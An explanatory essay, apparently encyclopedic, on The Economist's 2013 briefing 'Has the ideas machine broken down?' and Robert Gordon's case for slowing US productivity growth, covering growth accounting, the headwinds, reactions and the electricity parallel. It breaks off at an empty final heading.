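# The Economist's 2013 briefing "Has the ideas machine broken down?" and Robert J. Gordon's case for slow growth

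## Gordon's growth argument before January 2013

The Economist's *Has the ideas machine broken down?* (2013) is a briefing, a long unsigned article, on whether new technology had stopped driving economic growth in rich countries. It appeared on 12 January 2013. The issue's cover and its editorial, *The great innovation debate* (2013), compared the flush toilet with recent inventions. Robert J. Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University in Illinois, had already presented a similar comparison to several audiences. The briefing took much of the case for slowing growth from Gordon's work before siding against it.

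### How economists measure growth

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Over long periods it largely determines how fast living standards can rise, since the other way to produce more per person is to work more hours. It can go up because workers have better machines, or more of them, or because the workers are more skilled or better managed. To separate these causes, economists use growth accounting, a method that the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957. The agency that compiles the official US figures sets the method out in its handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*. It starts from an equation for output:

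Q = A × f(K, L)

Here Q is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, f is the rule that turns capital and labour into output, and A is the state of technology. Rewritten in growth rates, the equation becomes:

ΔA/A ≈ ΔQ/Q − α(ΔK/K) − (1 − α)(ΔL/L)

The sign Δ means the change over a period, so ΔQ/Q is the growth rate of output. The weight α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. The term on the left, ΔA/A, is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more or better labour and capital cannot explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and a third of income goes to the owners of capital. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth, labour for about 0.7, and total factor productivity for the remaining 1.3.

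Economists cannot observe A, or total factor productivity, directly, so they calculate it as a remainder. It measures technology well only if markets are competitive and doubling both inputs doubles output. It also includes the effects of better management and economies of scale. Labour productivity is a different measure. In the example it grows by 2%, of which 1.3 points come from total factor productivity and 0.7 from the extra capital behind each hour of work. Gordon uses labour productivity, so a slowdown in his figure may mean that inventions have become less useful, but it may also mean that firms are investing less or that workers' skills are improving more slowly.

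The Economist similarly divided growth into two kinds, extensive and intensive. Extensive growth comes from adding workers, schooling and capital, and it has diminishing returns because each addition goes to a less valuable use than the one before. Intensive growth comes from finding better ways to use what an economy already has, and it can raise incomes indefinitely.

By the 1980s computers looked like an obvious source of intensive growth, yet the productivity figures were poor. In *We'd better watch out*, a book review for the New York Times, Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the common explanations of the puzzle, one of which is that computers made up only a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. In growth accounting, an input that earns 1% of income adds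 only a tenth of a point to growth even when its quantity rises by 10% a year. Gordon accepts this explanation for the 1970s and 1980s.

### Three industrial revolutions

In his August 2012 working paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon deals only with the United States and looks ahead from 2007 as though the financial crisis had not happened. He starts with the very long run, using Britain for the early centuries, when output per person grew by roughly 0.2% a year between 1300 and 1700. Growth picked up after 1750, peaked in the United States in the mid-20th century, and has slowed since. Gordon infers that rapid growth may be a single episode rather than the normal condition of an economy.

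Gordon ties this rise and fall to three clusters of inventions. The first industrial revolution (1750–1830) brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second (1870–1900) brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and indoor plumbing. Its follow-up inventions, such as air conditioning and the interstate highways, were still changing daily life in the 1960s. The third began around 1960 with commercial computers and led to the web and mobile phones.

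Gordon argued that many of the gains from the second industrial revolution could happen only once. Travel speeds rose from that of a horse to the Boeing 707's 550 miles an hour in 1958, and airliners have since become slightly slower to save fuel. The American population went from 75% rural to 80% urban. Indoor temperatures became comfortable all year. Running water ended the chore of carrying water into the home. According to one survey from the 1880s, the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water.

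Computers replaced much labour too, but a lot of this happened early. Telephone operators disappeared in the 1960s, memory typewriters ended retyping in the 1970s, and cash machines and bar-code scanners were spreading by 1980. The web and online commerce brought a further burst of labour savings in the late 1990s. Gordon argues that after about 2002 the new products were mostly entertainment and communication devices, which were smaller but did familiar things and no longer replaced much human work.

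The productivity record is the main evidence for Gordon's argument. A September 2012 edition of his paper *Is US economic growth over?* gives the growth rates to two decimal places. Dividing 69.3 by each rate yields the number of years output per hour would take to double.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, % a year | Years to double | Gordon's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.33 | 30 | Second industrial revolution and its follow-ups |
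| 1972–1996 | 1.38 | 50 | Those gains run out; computers are still too few to replace them |
| 1996–2004 | 2.46 | 28 | The web and online commerce |
| 2004–2012 | 1.33 | 52 | The gains from computers fade |

Output per hour doubles about once in a generation at the 1891–1972 growth rate, but takes most of a working life or longer to double at the 2004–12 rate. Gordon stresses that the second industrial revolution supported fast growth for 81 years and the third for only eight.

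The growth rates are consistent with Gordon's account, but they do not show what caused the growth, and some of the timing is hard to explain. Output per person grew slowly between 1906 and 1928, just when electricity, cars and plumbing were reaching American cities. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suspects poor measurement. The fastest growth came in 1928–50, a period that included a world war and ended with heavy military spending. ITIF's *No More Growth?*, a November 2012 critique from a Washington think tank that favours technology policy, objected to Gordon's choice of periods, arguing that productivity is volatile from year to year and had grown by more than 3% in both 2009 and 2010. Gordon's figure for 2010–12 is 0.5% a year. Periods this short can support either side, so a verdict on computers based on eight years also calls for caution.

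### How much computers made up

Gordon then compares actual output per hour with what earlier growth rates would have produced. In early 2012, US output per hour was $53.90 in 2005 prices. It would have been $49.60 if productivity had stayed on its 1972–96 trend, and $83.20 if it had stayed on the faster 1948–72 trend.

The revival of 1996–2004 therefore left output per hour $4.30, or about 9%, above the slow trend. Nearly all of that gain came from eight years in which growth ran about 1.1 points faster than before. The fast trend is $33.60, or about 68%, above the slow one. Gordon divides 9 by 68 and concludes that the computer revival made up for only about 13% of what the country lost when the second industrial revolution faded.

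The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion needs several assumptions. One, that the slow trend shows what would have happened without computers, is not quite true, because computers were in use throughout 1972–96 and Gordon says they kept growth in those years from being even slower. The baseline already includes that contribution, so the 13% measures the revival rather than computing as a whole.

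Another assumption is that the 1948–72 trend could have lasted and that the second industrial revolution explains all of it. Gordon hedges this with the words "to the extent that". The post-war decades had the fastest growth in the whole record, at an implied rate of about 2.7% a year. If the fast trend instead uses Gordon's average of 2.33% for 1891–1972, it reaches only about $72.50 in 2012, and the share of the shortfall that computers made up rises to about 19%. That share is still small, so Gordon's broad point holds, though the precise figure changes. The calculation also treats the gains from computers as complete by 2012, which Gordon's critics would dispute.

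### Toilets or gadgets

To illustrate the difference, Gordon asks people to choose between two options. With option A, they keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, but they can't use anything invented since. With option B, they get everything invented in the decade up to 2012, including Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but they give up running water and indoor toilets. They would have to carry water in and waste out, and use an outhouse even at 3am on a rainy night. Gordon reports that audiences usually laugh, because option A is so obviously better.

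The choice shows that plumbing is worth more in total than ten years of consumer electronics, but not which adds more to growth, because growth depends on what changes from one year to the next. Suppose a household would want $30,000 a year to give up plumbing and $3,000 to give up every gadget since 2002. It would choose option A. Yet over the decade the gadgets made it $3,000 a year better off, while the plumbing, which it had all along, added nothing. For the same reason, the choice can't be used to judge future inventions.

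The two options are also unequal. The choice sets the toilet, which took decades to reach most homes, and every computer built before 2002 against a single decade of electronics. A fairer test of growth would compare what one decade added with what another did. Gordon's productivity rates come closer to doing that, and his argument has to depend on them.

### Six headwinds and three kinds of number

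Gordon does not predict that invention will stop, and he recalls how badly earlier pessimists misjudged the telephone and talking films. In the last part of the paper, he assumes that innovation continues as it did in 1987–2007, when output per person grew by 1.8% a year. He considers this generous because those years include the internet boom. He then subtracts from that rate the effects of six "headwinds", forces that slow growth regardless of innovation.

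| Headwind | How it works, according to Gordon | Growth left, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Demography | Baby-boomers retire, so hours worked per person fall | 1.6 |
| Education | Americans' years of schooling have stopped rising | 1.4 |
| Inequality | The top 1% take a large part of income growth | 0.9 |
| Globalisation | Cheaper foreign labour holds down American wages | 0.7 |
| Energy and environment | Carbon taxes leave households less to spend | 0.5 |
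| Debt | Repayment, higher taxes and lower benefits cut spending | 0.2 |

Some of Gordon's subtractions are better supported than others. Those for demography and education come from government projections of the labour force and from work by the economist Dale Jorgenson. The one for inequality comes from tax data showing that average household income grew by 1.3% a year between 1993 and 2008, while the income of the bottom 99% grew by only 0.75%. For globalisation, energy and debt, Gordon describes a mechanism and states a number. A September commentary on the economics website Econlib (2012) did not assess the 0.3 points for debt because Gordon had not given enough data to reconstruct them.

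The table also changes measure partway down. The first two steps concern GDP per person, but from inequality onwards Gordon tracks the income and spending of the bottom 99%, and he notes that the final subtractions need not reduce GDP growth. ITIF emphasized this point, arguing that education is the only headwind that affects productivity. The economist John Cochrane raised a related objection in August 2012. He distinguished a "level effect", which makes a country poorer once, from a "growth effect", which slows its growth every year. An income of $100,000 that grows by 2% a year reaches $738,000 by 2100. A policy that cuts output by 20% delays that rise by about a decade, whereas cutting the growth rate to 1% leaves only $300,000. Cochrane thought most of the headwinds were level effects. However, Gordon's horizon is 20 to 50 years, and a level effect that takes decades to arrive would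 look like slow growth to the people living through it.

The paper's growth rates up to 2007 and productivity figures up to 2012 are historical, while its rate of 1.4% a year for GDP per person in 2007–27 is a forecast. Gordon first presented that forecast in October 2006, and it allows only for demography and education. By early 2012 output per person was 8% or 9% below the forecast path, mostly because of the recession that Gordon had set aside.

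The third kind is a smooth curve that Gordon calls a "provocative fantasy", on which growth in GDP per person sinks to 0.2% a year by 2100, the rate of medieval England. Gordon says he picked 0.2% for "shock value" and that the particular numbers do not matter. The headwinds do not really support the curve, because subtracting them gives 0.2% growth in the consumption of the bottom 99%, while the curve shows GDP per person for everybody. Even on this path, income per person would almost double, from $44,800 in 2007 to about $87,000 in 2100.

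### Cowen's *The Great Stagnation*

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reached a wide public with a similar argument before Gordon did. He published *The Great Stagnation* in January 2011 as a $4 e-book of 15,000 words, according to Klein's (2011) Washington Post review, also titled *The Great Stagnation*. In *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes*, a New York Times column, Cowen (2011) recalls that his grandmother, born in 1905, had seen the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and flush toilets, the last of which Gordon also uses as an example. Cowen finds no comparable improvements since his birth in 1962.

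Cowen argues in the book that America grew rich on "low-hanging fruit" and has now picked most of it. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists the fruit as free land, technological breakthroughs, and clever children who had not yet been to school. Schooling is the clearest case, because high-school completion rose from about 6% of Americans of the relevant age in 1900 to about 80% by the late 1960s, and nobody can repeat that rise. Cowen also relied on the economist Charles Jones, who attributed some 80% of the growth in American incomes between 1950 and 1993 to rising education and a growing share of workers in research, neither of which can increase for ever. Cowen grants that people enjoy the internet but points out that it produces little revenue and few jobs.

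Cowen looks at the income of the median family, which would have been above $90,000 by the time of the book had it kept growing at its earlier post-war rate, while Gordon looks mainly at output per hour. The Cato review objected to Cowen's measure because GDP per person had held up much better than median income since 1973, and a shortage of land or new ideas should have slowed both. By that argument, much of Cowen's stagnation is about who received the gains, which Gordon treats separately as the inequality headwind.

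Cowen and Gordon differ more sharply about the future. In an interview with the podcast EconTalk (2011), Cowen expected growth to improve once new fields of research began to produce results. Such a recovery is harder to reconcile with Gordon's list of things that can happen only once, and Gordon does not count on one. The disagreement was open by 2016, when Cowen (2016) argued against pessimism, chiefly Gordon's, in *Is innovation over?*

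### The reception up to December 2012

Gordon's paper quickly drew attention. Within days Cochrane wrote of a "big splash", and the economics writer Tim Harford called it the summer's most talked about working paper in economics. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. quoted Harford's phrase in a hostile review of September 2012, the Breakthrough Institute's *Is Economic Growth Coming to an End?* Pielke could find no steady decline in the growth of American GDP per person since 1950, and objected that Gordon had dismissed centuries of English progress during which average income rose two and a half times. The two barely disagree about the English numbers, since growth of 0.2% a year more than doubles income over four centuries. Pielke's objection about America is more damaging, because the step declines in growth after 1950 depend on where Gordon draws the boundaries between periods. By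 the end of the year Gordon had also made the argument in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Physics Today's *Is innovation inevitably slowing down, rendering economic growth prospects "dismal"?* (2013) brought to physicists' attention.

The reply closest to the later debate was *Is Growth Over?*, a blog post of 26 December by the economist and New York Times columnist Paul Krugman (2012). Krugman accepts the three industrial revolutions and agrees that the second was by far the most dramatic, but denies that the third has mostly run its course. He begins by imagining robots that could do everything a person can do. Output per person would then have no limit, because the robots' owners could always add more of them. Krugman thought that machines that think as people do were not close, but that they might not be necessary. With enough recorded data, computers were learning to do things such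 as recognising speech by methods quite unlike human understanding, and many more tasks were becoming suitable for machines.

In the post, Krugman worked through only one example, speech recognition, and did not estimate how much smart machines would add to productivity. He did not dispute Gordon's figures up to 2012, only the forecast Gordon drew from them. He also worried that smart machines might reduce the demand for workers, including highly educated ones, so that society grew ever richer while all the gains went to whoever owned the robots. For most households the result would be much like Gordon's inequality headwind, although Krugman expected far more from technology than Gordon did.

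## How The Economist presented the pessimists' case

The cover of the 12 January issue showed Rodin's statue *The Thinker* sitting on a toilet. Townhall's *Rethinking Innovation*, an American opinion column, quotes the caption as "Will we ever invent anything this useful again?" Inside, the magazine ran a short leader with advice for governments and a much longer briefing on the evidence. In the briefing's subheading, The Economist rejected the idea that innovation had stopped driving growth, writing that it was getting more attention "but it is not well founded".

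The briefing still gives the pessimists' case a lot of space. It opens in a booming Silicon Valley, where Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, thinks American innovation is "somewhere between dire straits and dead". It then presents the case for stagnation using growth statistics, the yield of research, and everyday experience. The magazine credits Gordon with some of the statistics and with the idea that most of the fundamental inventions have been made. It attributes the rest to other people or gives no source.

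### Growth statistics

According to The Economist, output per person was growing by more than 1% a year in Britain by 1906 and by 2.5% a year in mid-century America. American growth then fell from a post-war peak above 3% to just over 2% in the 1970s, and to below 1% in the 2000s. The magazine cites Gordon only for the matching figures on output per hour. Some of the other figures probably also come from his August 2012 paper, because its long-run series switches from Britain to the United States in 1906.

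The briefing's figure for the 2000s, "below 1%", fits Gordon's paper less well. That decade ended in a severe recession, which Gordon had set aside, and his own rate for 1987–2007 is 1.8%. A reader who saw only the briefing's figure would think stagnation had gone further than Gordon claimed, although his productivity figures for 2004–12 do include the recession years.

### The yield of research

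The next argument concerns the amount of invention. The magazine took its main evidence from Cowen, who had relied on the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, starts from the puzzle that Americans' income per person had grown at a steady rate of about 1.8% a year for 125 years, even though their schooling had risen steeply and the share of workers doing research and development had tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. Most theories predict that such changes will speed up growth, at least for a while.

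Jones's answer is that the steady rate was itself a temporary boost. Each rise in schooling or research lifts growth for a time, and a long series of rises can look like a permanent trend. Jones models the discovery of ideas like this:

New ideas per year = δ × H^λ × A^φ

H is the world's research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for education, and A is the stock of existing ideas. The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, and φ is below 1. If the stock of ideas grows at a constant rate, that rate must be λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of H. Schooling and the share of workers in research cannot rise for ever, and once they level off, H can grow only as fast as the population. If λ were 0.5 and φ were 0, population growth of 1% a year would support growth in ideas of only 0.5% a year.

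These temporary boosts make up the 80% of American growth that Cowen cited, and world population growth accounts for less than 20%. In an earlier draft, Jones divided the temporary part into 30% from education and 50% from research. The paper's earlier title, "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth", describes its message better than the published one.

Jones gives a reason to expect an "upcoming" slowdown, whereas Gordon describes one that has already happened. Jones's evidence fits poorly with the magazine's growth statistics. He puts growth per person at 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970, a much smaller decline than the one in the briefing. The boosts from schooling and research were also still continuing in 1993, so their end cannot explain a slump that began two decades earlier.

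Jones also counts researchers in every country close enough to the technological frontier to contribute ideas. The Economist defines research intensity as the share of the workforce in "idea-generating industries", which leaves out researchers in other countries. If China and India train large numbers of scientists, world research effort can keep rising long after the American share has levelled off. Jones's model therefore gives some support to the magazine's hope, later in the briefing, that millions of people leaving subsistence farming will add to the world's supply of inventors.

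The Economist's other evidence on research comes from Pierre Azoulay of MIT and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern (a different Jones), who reckon that the average American research worker in 1950 contributed almost seven times as much to total factor productivity as one in 2000. That is a fall of just under 4% a year. However, the contribution per researcher can fall without any drop in the total amount of invention. If the number of researchers rises sevenfold and productivity grows at the same pace, each researcher contributes a seventh as much. The finding shows that the same progress now takes more researchers, and a country can sustain it as long as it can keep adding them.

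Benjamin Jones (2009) had already proposed a cause in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, arguing that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Innovators respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, which makes each of them less capable alone and more dependent on teams. As one measure of this, the briefing cites a rise of about a year in the typical age at first innovation between 1985 and 1997. This part of the pessimists' case has held up fairly well. Clancy's later review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports considerable agreement that steady research effort does not produce steady progress, at least on one way of measuring it.

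### Kitchens, aeroplanes and flying cars

The last argument The Economist gives for the pessimists, which it calls the simplest, is "the evidence of your senses". A kitchen of 1900 had an ice box and usually no running water or electric light. By 1970 a middle-class kitchen had a fridge, an electric or gas cooker and a dishwasher, and 40 years later it had much the same things with digital displays. In 2013 road travel was little faster than it had been 50 years earlier, airlines had given up supersonic flight, and nobody had been to the moon for 40 years. The magazine names no source for these examples, though travel speed is also one of Gordon's favourite examples. The magazine includes a microwave in its 1970 kitchen, but Gordon lists the microwave as the one appliance Americans were still waiting for at that time.

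In the medical example, American life expectancy at birth rose from 49 years around 1900 to 74 in 1980 and 78.7 in 2011. The gain per calendar year was nearly four months in the earlier period and a little under two in the later one. Some of the slowdown occurred because earlier gains came from saving infants, through clean water and safe milk. Saving an infant adds far more years to the average than curing a 75-year-old does, but like the change in indoor temperatures that Gordon cites, that gain could happen only once.

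Thiel's venture-capital firm, Founders Fund, supplied the best-known line: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." The Economist begins its reply here, objecting that science fiction was never a serious forecast and that computers have become far faster while planes have not. The magazine considers it a matter of taste whether the planes matter more, unless somebody can show an economic difference. The evidence for such a difference would be in the productivity figures, where Gordon's case is strongest.

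### What became of Gordon's argument

The magazine summarises one part of Gordon's paper very well. Gordon sorts the great inventions of the second industrial revolution into five groups, and the magazine's list of inventions that future ones will not match includes one from each: electricity, internal-combustion engines, plumbing, petrochemicals and the telephone.

The Economist also reports Gordon's idea that two centuries of growth might be just "one big wave". He had coined the phrase for something narrower. In *U.S. Economic Growth since 1870*, Gordon (1999) applied it to total factor productivity in American private business, excluding farming and housing. He gave the growth rates with simple measures of labour and capital, then again after adjusting for workers' education, the changing mix of equipment and how long firms kept old machinery in use.

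| Period | Simple measures, % a year | After Gordon's adjustments, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1871–1891 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1891–1913 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| 1913–1928 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 1928–1950 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| 1950–1964 | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| 1964–1972 | 2.07 | 1.69 |
| 1972–1979 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 1979–1988 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1988–1996 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The simple measures rise and fall like a wave. The adjusted ones look more like a plateau at about 1%, with faster growth between 1950 and 1972, so the shape depends partly on how growth is measured. Gordon still believed that the surge was a unique event that neither his generation nor the next would see again. His data ended in 1996, the year he later gave as the start of the computer revival.

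Stretching the phrase to two centuries barely distorts Gordon's view, since his 2012 paper also suggests that the growth of the past 250 years may be a unique episode. The briefing's omission of his second explanation for the wave is more interesting. In *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth*, Gordon (2000) suggested that limits on immigration and imports had raised American wages in the middle of the 20th century, and that high wages had pushed up productivity. Late in the briefing, The Economist presents a related idea, the economist Paul Romer's 1987 suggestion that plentiful foreign labour weakens the incentive to invest in productivity. The magazine calls this a heresy and does not mention that Gordon, its leading pessimist, had proposed something similar.

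The Economist departs further from Gordon when it says he sees the world "returning to a regime in which growth is mostly of the extensive sort". Gordon's paper does not use those terms, and two of his headwinds, demography and education, weaken extensive growth as well. Women's move into paid work, which added to extensive growth between 1965 and 1990, could also happen only once. Gordon's outlook is therefore worse than the magazine suggests, at least for America. The Economist also extends his argument to the world, whereas he guesses that a Canadian or Swedish economist would be much less alarmed.

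The briefing's most serious omission is the six headwinds that Gordon subtracts from growth. Much of the rest of the briefing presents evidence that computers can still contribute a lot, but this cannot refute his subtraction, which already assumes that innovation will continue.

The briefing covers some of the same subjects as Gordon but uses them differently. It cites Charles Jones on education. It offers expensive energy and globalisation as possible causes of the productivity slowdown, whereas Gordon uses them to explain why households would gain little even from healthy innovation. The briefing does not present demography or debt as obstacles to growth.

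Leaving out the headwinds is defensible, because the briefing is about innovation and most of the headwinds, as ITIF had argued, do not affect productivity. But if the briefing had mentioned that Gordon expected slow growth whatever happened to technology, readers would have known how much of his forecast it had not rebutted.

### The toilet test and the leader's advice

Gordon's choice between indoor plumbing and recent gadgets appears on the cover and in the leader, but not in the briefing. The Minnesota Star Tribune reprinted the leader as *Are big breakthroughs all behind us?* (2013). *Are big breakthroughs all behind us?* credits Gordon with "the toilet test of uninventiveness" and says that nobody has recently "come up with an invention half as useful". It then extends the point from gadgets to modern science in general.

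Gordon's version is easy to answer because people who choose the toilet lose only what has been invented since 2002. The choice would be much harder if they lost everything invented since 1970, including personal computers, mobile phones, the web and decades of new medicines. Most people might still keep the toilet, but the audience would probably not laugh. The version that goes back to 1970 therefore needs an argument beyond Gordon's test.

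Plumbing is also an odd symbol for a debate about productivity. In the 1999 article, Gordon named four clusters of inventions that had raised productivity and put indoor plumbing in a footnote, as a fifth cluster to add if one were considering consumers' welfare instead. By 2012 he counted it among the three central inventions of the second industrial revolution. The cover is a good reminder of how much plumbing improved people's lives, but it shows little about output per hour.

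The leader is more hopeful about the evidence. It attributes the drop in productivity growth since 2004 mainly to the economic crisis. The briefing contradicts this by dating the slowdown to 2005 and 2006, before the crisis began.

In the leader, The Economist calls government "the biggest danger" to innovation. It accepts that drug testing and limits on factory emissions are worthwhile, but argues that officials write far more rules than the public good requires and grant too many doubtful patents. It wants health care and education to make better use of information technology, and complains that unions have stopped governments from publishing performance data. It also wants the state to keep paying for basic research, in areas such as carbon capture.

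The briefing gives this ranking only weak support. It lists regulation as one of several possible causes of the slowdown since the 1970s, without estimating its cost. Another is that governments no longer create demand for new technology as they did through the Apollo programme and military spending, which would support a more active state. The advice did not come from Gordon either, whose paper discusses admitting skilled immigrants at greater length than cutting rules.

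### Who took it up

The new subheading on the 15 January reprint said that innovation "has slowed, but it could revive if government got out of the way". In the leader, The Economist had called a slowdown a risk and had asked for public investment as well as fewer rules. Townhall's columnist went further than the subheading, quoting the leader and the briefing to argue against bank regulation and President Obama's health-care law.

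The Washington Post covered the issue in *Can we ever do better than the toilet?* (2013). The article quotes the briefing's sentence about future innovation not changing the world as electricity and plumbing had, and attributes it to "the cover-story's author". It never mentions Gordon, whose view the sentence summarises in the briefing. The Post also asked Cowen for a reaction, and he called the piece "excellent" and said he was optimistic about the future. He thought there had been plenty of recent innovation, and that the real doubt was whether it had done much for the typical American's standard of living.

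Minnesota's public radio station built a programme around the briefing on 18 February. MPR News' *Has American innovation stalled?* (2013) listed Ryan Avent, an economics correspondent at The Economist, and the Harvard historian Nancy Koehn as guests. A website advertising offices in London's Silicon Roundabout technology district asked eight entrepreneurs and investors whether they shared the pessimism in The Economist. Most did not, and five responded in some form to Thiel's remark about flying cars. None discussed productivity statistics or mentioned Gordon. One complained that the article "rests on the familiar but false assumption" of a lost golden age, apparently mistaking the view the magazine had set out to reject for its own.

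Bloggers reacted in much the same way. One, replying to The Economist in March, quoted the passages on Thiel and Cowen and dismissed them as "a bunch of hot gas". Sloane, in *Is the Innovation Engine Running Out of Steam?*, described the cover and repeated the argument about travel speeds. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who blogs about innovation, was more thorough. He quoted both the leader and the briefing, cited Gordon's own paper for the forecast that incomes might take almost a century to double, and sided with the magazine.

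The most substantial of these replies was Seabright's (2013) column for the French newspaper Le Monde, *Sommes-nous arrivés au bout de l'innovation technologique?*, which began with the cover and then questioned whether economic accounts could settle the matter. A mobile phone costs a few tens of euros a month and has changed how people organise their lives, while a new medical technology may cost tens of thousands of euros per patient and prolong a difficult life by a few months. National income gives the expensive treatment more weight, so it is a poor guide to which invention did more good. This objection applies to Gordon's figures as much as to the optimists' hopes, though Seabright names neither Gordon nor his paper.

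Within about two months, the package had set off discussion in at least three countries, but there is little sign that it made Gordon's argument better known. ITIF had already noted the "widespread attention" to his paper in November, two months before the briefing, and most people who responded to the magazine did not mention him. The responses mentioned Thiel's flying cars and the toilet more often than the productivity figures.

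Other writers responded directly to Gordon. The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* retells the toilet choice with its 2002 cut-off, which appears in his paper but not in the magazine. The Moscow Times' *Rumors of the End of US Growth Exaggerated* (2013) came out ten days after the briefing, but it also disputes Gordon's reading of the industrial revolutions. It points to statistical methods that learn from the vast amounts of data collected online, cites Apple's voice assistant Siri as an early product, and predicts uses in search, supply chains and services. It concedes that nobody could yet quantify what these would add to productivity or GDP.

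## The optimists' case from computing and robotics, and Gordon's replies

After presenting the pessimists' case, The Economist argues that computers raise productivity only after a delay, that electricity also raised it in fits and starts, that computing power grows exponentially, and that machines were already doing things that had seemed impossible ten years earlier. Gordon never answered the briefing point by point, but he had addressed several of these claims three weeks before it appeared, in his Wall Street Journal essay *Why Innovation Won't Save Us* (Gordon, 2012). After a year of public argument, he returned to them at greater length in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014).

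### Delayed gains

The Economist argues that investment in information technology takes time to raise productivity, citing the economists Susanto Basu and John Fernald, who put the lag at five to 15 years. By that estimate, the slowdown of 2004 reflected technology from 1989 to 1999. The magazine calls this technology "definitely pre-Google", which is slightly too strong, since Google dates from 1998.

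Basu and Fernald, in *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*, attribute the delay to work that national accounts leave out. A firm that buys computers also has to train its staff and reorganise. In the meantime it produces less for sale, so its measured productivity falls. Later the firm produces more because it is better organised, and since statisticians do not count organisation as an input, the gain appears as growth in total factor productivity. If this is right, productivity should rise fastest in industries that invested heavily some years ago, and more slowly in those investing heavily now.

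Basu and Fernald found this pattern in 37 American industries that use computers but do not make them. Industries with more computer investment in 1987–2000 tended to have a bigger pick-up in productivity growth in 2000–04, while those with more investment during 2000–04 tended to have a smaller one. Investment in the two periods together explains about a fifth of the variation between industries. Basu and Fernald call the results "preliminary and tentative" and warn that they do not establish causation.

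| Growth in total factor productivity, % a year | 1987–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries making information technology | 6.84 | 14.85 | 9.39 |
| All other industries | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.98 |
| Retail trade | 2.48 | 4.52 | 4.48 |
| Finance (excluding insurance) | 0.27 | 2.84 | 3.88 |

These growth rates support most of The Economist's account of the 1990s, which attributes that decade's surge to the makers of computers and phones alone. The other industries, taken together, did improve mainly after 2000, but shops and banks sped up well before then.

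The timing is a bigger problem for the optimists. American firms invested most heavily in information technology in the late 1990s. With a lag of five to 15 years, investment from 1995 to 2000 should have raised productivity growth between 2000 and 2015, yet growth fell in the middle of that period. Basu and Fernald, whose data end in 2004, do not judge whether the slowdown would last. Their evidence fits Gordon's view that the gains arrived late and then ran out at least as well as it fits the optimists' view.

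Gordon accepts a short lag, which he uses to explain why productivity kept growing quickly until 2004 even though the investment boom had ended by 2002. Airport check-in kiosks, for example, date from the late 1990s, but airlines installed them in 2001–04. But he thinks few further gains remained. By 2005, he says, offices had the web-linked computers and flat screens they were still using almost a decade later. His own economics department had the same number of support staff in 2013 as in 2002, though one department is a small sample.

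The Economist also points to much longer delays. Steam made its largest contribution to British growth about a century after James Watt's engines went on sale, and electricity took about four decades to have a broad effect. A post on the magazine's Free Exchange blog, which an investment blog reproduced as *The Economist on Innovation and the Illusion of Stasis* (2013), uses the car to explain such delays. The first cars were expensive and not much faster than the alternatives in crowded streets, and drivers had few places to buy petrol. Cars became important only after governments built roads and rewrote traffic laws, suppliers set up fuel networks, and cities spread out. Anyone who assumed that everything else would stay the same would have badly underestimated the car.

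The Moscow Times made the same point about electricity. Someone who stopped measuring its effects 45 years after Edison's power station of 1882 would have seen factories only just learning to reorganise around it. Gordon dates the computer age from about 1960, and 45 years after that is 2005, so on this comparison he gave up too early. But The Economist puts the delay for electricity at four decades, and four decades after 1960 is 2000, in the middle of the revival that Gordon says is over. If the count starts with the web, the four decades end in the 2030s. The historical delays therefore fit either side's argument, depending on the starting date.

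Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the information technology revolution over?*, estimated how much information technology was still adding to productivity. They found a significant contribution after 2004, though smaller than in 1995–2004. They concluded that the revolution was not over, but described the evidence as "far from conclusive".

### The electricity parallel

The briefing's next argument comes from Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago. A chart compares American productivity in the age of electricity, starting in 1870, with that in the computer age, starting in 1970. In both, growth was slow at first and then surged. Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, adds that growth in the electrical age also slowed, at about the same stage as the computer age's slowdown of 2004–12, and then sped up again.

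How well the two ages match depends on how they are lined up. Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, compares 1890–1940 with 1970–2020, which puts 80 years between matching dates instead of the briefing's 100. The slow years 2004–12 then correspond to 1924–32, which includes the start of the Great Depression, rather than to 1904–12. Neither age has an obvious first year, so a researcher has some freedom to choose the alignment that makes the two curves match best.

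Even a very close match would be a single case, and electricity is a technology already known to have succeeded. Syverson acknowledges in the 2018 slides that some past technologies disappointed, and a comparison with one of those would predict no second surge. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, had already found important differences between the two eras. Electricity was more widely adopted, and the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era. Electricity also spread during the same decades as cars and running water, which may account for part of the surge.

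Electricity had slow decades too, so one slow decade does not prove that a technology is exhausted. But the parallel does not show how likely computing is to recover as electricity did.

### The chessboard

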